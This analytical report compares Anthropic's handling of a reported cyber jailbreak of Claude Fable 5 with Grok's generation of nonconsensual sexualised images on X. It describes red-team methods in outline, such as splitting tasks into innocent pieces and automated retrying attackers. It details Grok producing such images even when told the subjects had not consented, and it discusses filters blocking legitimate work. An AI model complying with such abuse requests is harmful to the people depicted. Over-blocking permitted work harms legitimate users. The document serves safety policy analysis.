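The evidence for this comes from the company that had the most to gain from it. There was also a reasonable case for caution on 12 June, when nobody could be sure how far the technique would extend. A prompt that exposes minor flaws in one codebase might expose serious ones in another, and Mythos-class models were better at finding such flaws than anything else on sale. But that uncertainty was a better reason to test the technique quickly than to separate users by nationality, because a bypass works as well for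 a citizen as for a foreign national.

Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to recalling a product. It argued that every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses, so the same standard would halt nearly all new releases. It also said the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law.

### What the 19 days bought

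The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company said that in the rest, the model might give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. It also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, had examined the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

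The 99% figure covers one technique and does not show how well the new classifier handles variations that Amazon did not report. Even if the classifier missed only 1% of attempts using that technique, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of getting through at least once in 69 independent tries, though a service can notice someone who makes that many.

Retraining the classifier took at most 19 days, and probably less, because the same period included government tests and negotiations. That met the target of "days to weeks" that Anthropic had set in 2025. The repair was also unusually safe, because nobody could use the bypass on Fable while the model was offline.

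The added safety burdened legitimate users, who went 19 days without the model and then got it back with a stricter filter. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more. A company under pressure to close one gap has an incentive to accept such errors, because the government was testing whether the technique still worked and nobody was waiting to approve the false-positive rate.

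### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The dispute was partly about how serious a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Developers and officials had no shared measure of severity, so Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

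The level depends on the sum of four scores:

- Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. It scores highest if it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts.
- Breadth measures how many different targets or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponisation measures how little effort an attacker who already knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
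- Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher has kept confidential gets zero.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise, for example if the company has no quick way to fix the problem.

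Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before it became public would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today, because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw.

By the same reasoning, the Amazon technique would probably be CJS-0, since Anthropic found that weaker models could do everything the report described. The government's response would have suited a far higher level. The scale might have helped the two sides argue about the same thing, but they would still have had to agree whether to score what the technique had produced or what it might produce next.

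Measuring capability gain against other available models makes sense for estimating added harm, but it can reduce each developer's duty to respond to jailbreaks even as the total risk grows. If one developer releases a very capable model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of every better-protected model count as less severe, because attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

Anthropic proposed to respond faster to more severe jailbreaks. For the worst, such as one that attackers are using to disrupt power grids, it promised to begin preliminary measures as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It also set up a reward programme for people who report jailbreaks and announced a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Both shorten the time before the company notices a problem.

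### Complaints about blocked work

Many users thought Fable's filters were too strict, although the government thought they were too weak. One security practitioner told SecurityBrief US that ordinary defensive terms, such as the catalogue numbers of known vulnerabilities, often triggered the fallback to Opus 4.8. The practitioner cited a "roughly 5% false-positive rate", which misreads Anthropic's figure, and said the rate in their own tests was much higher. Their experience is still consistent with Anthropic's figure.

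The blogger thezvi described the range of blocked biology questions as "sometimes comically" broad. The founder of a company that directs requests to different AI models told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that the interruptions were one reason its users wanted to rely less on Claude. A developer will notice this commercial cost even if no regulator counts false positives.

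When Fable returned in July, some users thought Anthropic had made it less capable. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside benchmarking company showed within a day that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. People who measure models also complained that a score for Fable was therefore partly a score for Opus.

In September, Anthropic published results for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of tasks carried out through a computer's command line. The two models share the same weights, so the difference comes from the safeguards. Paddo points out that the tasks had nothing to do with cyberattacks.

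Anthropic responded fastest to the complaint about its plan to limit some answers about AI development without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported on 10 June, a day after the release, that the company had dropped the plan. Willison quotes the company's apology for having "made the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic would now visibly send flagged requests about AI development to Opus 4.8, as in biology and cybersecurity.

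This was quick because Anthropic changed what happened after a flag but kept the same criteria for flagging. False positives in the same area could continue, but users would know when one occurred and could take the work elsewhere. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

Anthropic's general reply to the complaints was that it had chosen strict filters to release Fable sooner, instead of holding it back for weeks or months while it refined them. This is a fair defence if the company later refines the filters, and its record over the following months gives some evidence about whether it does.

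### Repairing the false positives

Anthropic made the first large fix on 7 August, 59 days after launch. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a new classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Before retraining the classifier, staff spent several weeks rewriting its rules to describe harmless uses in detail, with advice from internal and external experts.

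The change mainly helped doctors and nurses doing clinical work and people with questions about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork. Fable continued to pass requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers still could not use Fable for their research. The company gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter that blocked all work on such toxins would also have blocked the drug's development.

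An 85% cut is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not give the starting rate. If 40 of every 100 health questions had triggered a fallback, six would still do so. Anthropic also gave no catch rates from before and after the change, saying only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from a higher threshold. The detailed rewrite of the rules suggests that the classifier did improve, since moving a threshold would not have required it.

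An improvement for cybersecurity followed on 1 September, with Fable 5.1. Axios reports that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions per session. It also reports 85% fewer for biology, which seems to be the August improvement rather than a new one.

In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that it chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at cyberattacks, but that the filters produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. Both can be true because the company also changed what it meant to block. The filters let anyone use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the code that developers write and read. They still block looking for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work from because they lack the source code. The filters were still more likely to interrupt users than those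 on Opus 5, a less capable model.

The new policy is hard to reconcile with the events of June. Amazon's report had mostly described Fable finding vulnerabilities in code, and Anthropic trained a classifier to block this before the model returned. Less than three months later, Anthropic allowed much the same behaviour for every user. The filters might still block the reported exploit demonstration, depending on how far it went. But the change supports Anthropic's original argument that the behaviour was low-risk, and it suggests that Anthropic adopted at least part of the stricter filtering to get Fable back online.

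Anthropic tested whether the filters had become much easier to beat as false positives fell. It used an automated attacker that could call the model up to 400 times on each task, learning from every block and going back to try another approach. Fable 5.1 resisted the attacker about as well as Fable 5. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model, so the filters limited attackers to what a weaker model could do but did not stop them completely.

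Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, spent about 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for publicly known flaws. It never got a working exploit from Fable alone. In 10 sessions, its testers split a task into innocent-looking pieces without revealing the target or the purpose. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, but only after a weaker model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have achieved comparable results without Fable, but it does not report testing this.

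Gray Swan's automated attacker asked for information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use topics. It got useful answers on two of the dual-use topics and none of the harmful ones. That is a good result, though the true success rate for harmful requests could still be as high as about 3%. A third company, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon.

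Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November with the same division into two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through Anthropic's recently expanded verification programmes. Retraining cannot distinguish a penetration tester or virologist from a criminal who makes an identical request, but these programmes let legitimate users prove who they are. Independent security researchers and others without an institution behind them may find it harder to do so.

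### Grok and the photographs on X

The Grok case began in late December 2025, when X made it easy for users to have Grok edit pictures that other people had posted. Users began replying to photographs of women with requests to put them in bikinis or remove their clothes. Grok posted the results publicly, including some pictures of children.

Reuters reported on the practice on 2 January 2026. In one ten-minute period that day, its reporters counted 102 requests to put people in bikinis, and Grok fully complied with at least 21. The New York Times later estimated that Grok had produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. The campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated about 3 million sexualised images over the 11 days to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

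The campaign group reached its figure by classifying a random sample of 20,000 images and scaling up the result. It did not have the requests that produced the images, so its total includes both altered photographs of real people and images that Grok generated from a written description. The number of real victims is therefore uncertain. But the two estimates, reached by different methods, imply similar rates of roughly 200,000 and 270,000 images a day.

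On 9 January, X limited Grok's image tools on its network to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could make such pictures and made those users easier to identify, but subscribers could still use the tools as before. People could also still use Grok's separate app and website. The British prime minister's office said the change insulted victims by turning an unlawful service into a premium one.

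On 14 January, X announced the first restriction aimed at the content. Grok's account on the network would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. A filter cannot detect whether the person in a photograph has agreed to the edit, so X blocked all such edits as a safety margin, including those that people request for photographs of themselves.

Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok with fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another. In many requests they told the chatbot that the person pictured had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests (82%) around the time of the announcement, and for 29 of 43 (67%) about two weeks later. With so few requests, a difference of that size would occur by chance about one time in ten. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same kind of request.

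The refusals by other chatbots show that the harm was already known and not technically hard to block. Sexual images made without consent were a familiar form of abuse long before Grok, and xAI's rules already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people. Public posts also made the abuse visible within hours. A better method of detecting unfamiliar threats would therefore have helped little.

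Governments acted while X was still changing its rules. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced one on 14 January, the day X restricted the edits. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January, and the UK's data protection regulator followed on 3 February. The threat of fines or further blocks gave X a reason to act that the victims' complaints had not, though opening an investigation is not a finding of fault.

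### How the two responses compare

| | Claude Fable 5 | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Who exposed the problem | Amazon researchers | Victims, other users and reporters |
| Service during the repair | Offline | Running, with growing restrictions |
| Time to the main repair | 19 days after the government's order | 12 days after the Reuters report |
| Result when tested | Over 99% of uses of the reported technique blocked | 29 of 43 requests still succeeded |
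| Harm in the meantime | None publicly known | An estimated 1.8 to 3 million sexualised images |
| Who forced the change | The US government | Governments, regulators and public pressure |

xAI responded in fewer days than Anthropic, but its fix often failed when Reuters reporters tested it independently. Anthropic's fix seems to have worked on the technique it was meant to block, but Anthropic ran that test itself. The tests also measure different things, because Anthropic had to stop one known technique, while xAI had to stop a kind of request that users could word in many different ways.

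The difference in harm had little to do with either company's filters. A person who finds a software flaw with Fable still has to turn it into an attack, which leaves time to repair the software. An altered photograph causes harm as soon as other people see it, and deleting it later does not undo that. Also, few people knew about the Fable bypass, whereas anyone on X could copy a request from the replies under a photograph.

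Switching the feature off before repairing it is much easier to justify for harm of the second kind. At the average rates implied by the two estimates, a pause from 3 to 8 January alone would have prevented between 1.2 and 1.6 million images, and users would have gone six days without a picture editor. Anthropic's customers lost their most capable model for three times as long because of a technique that, by the company's account, gave attackers nothing they could not get from models already on sale.
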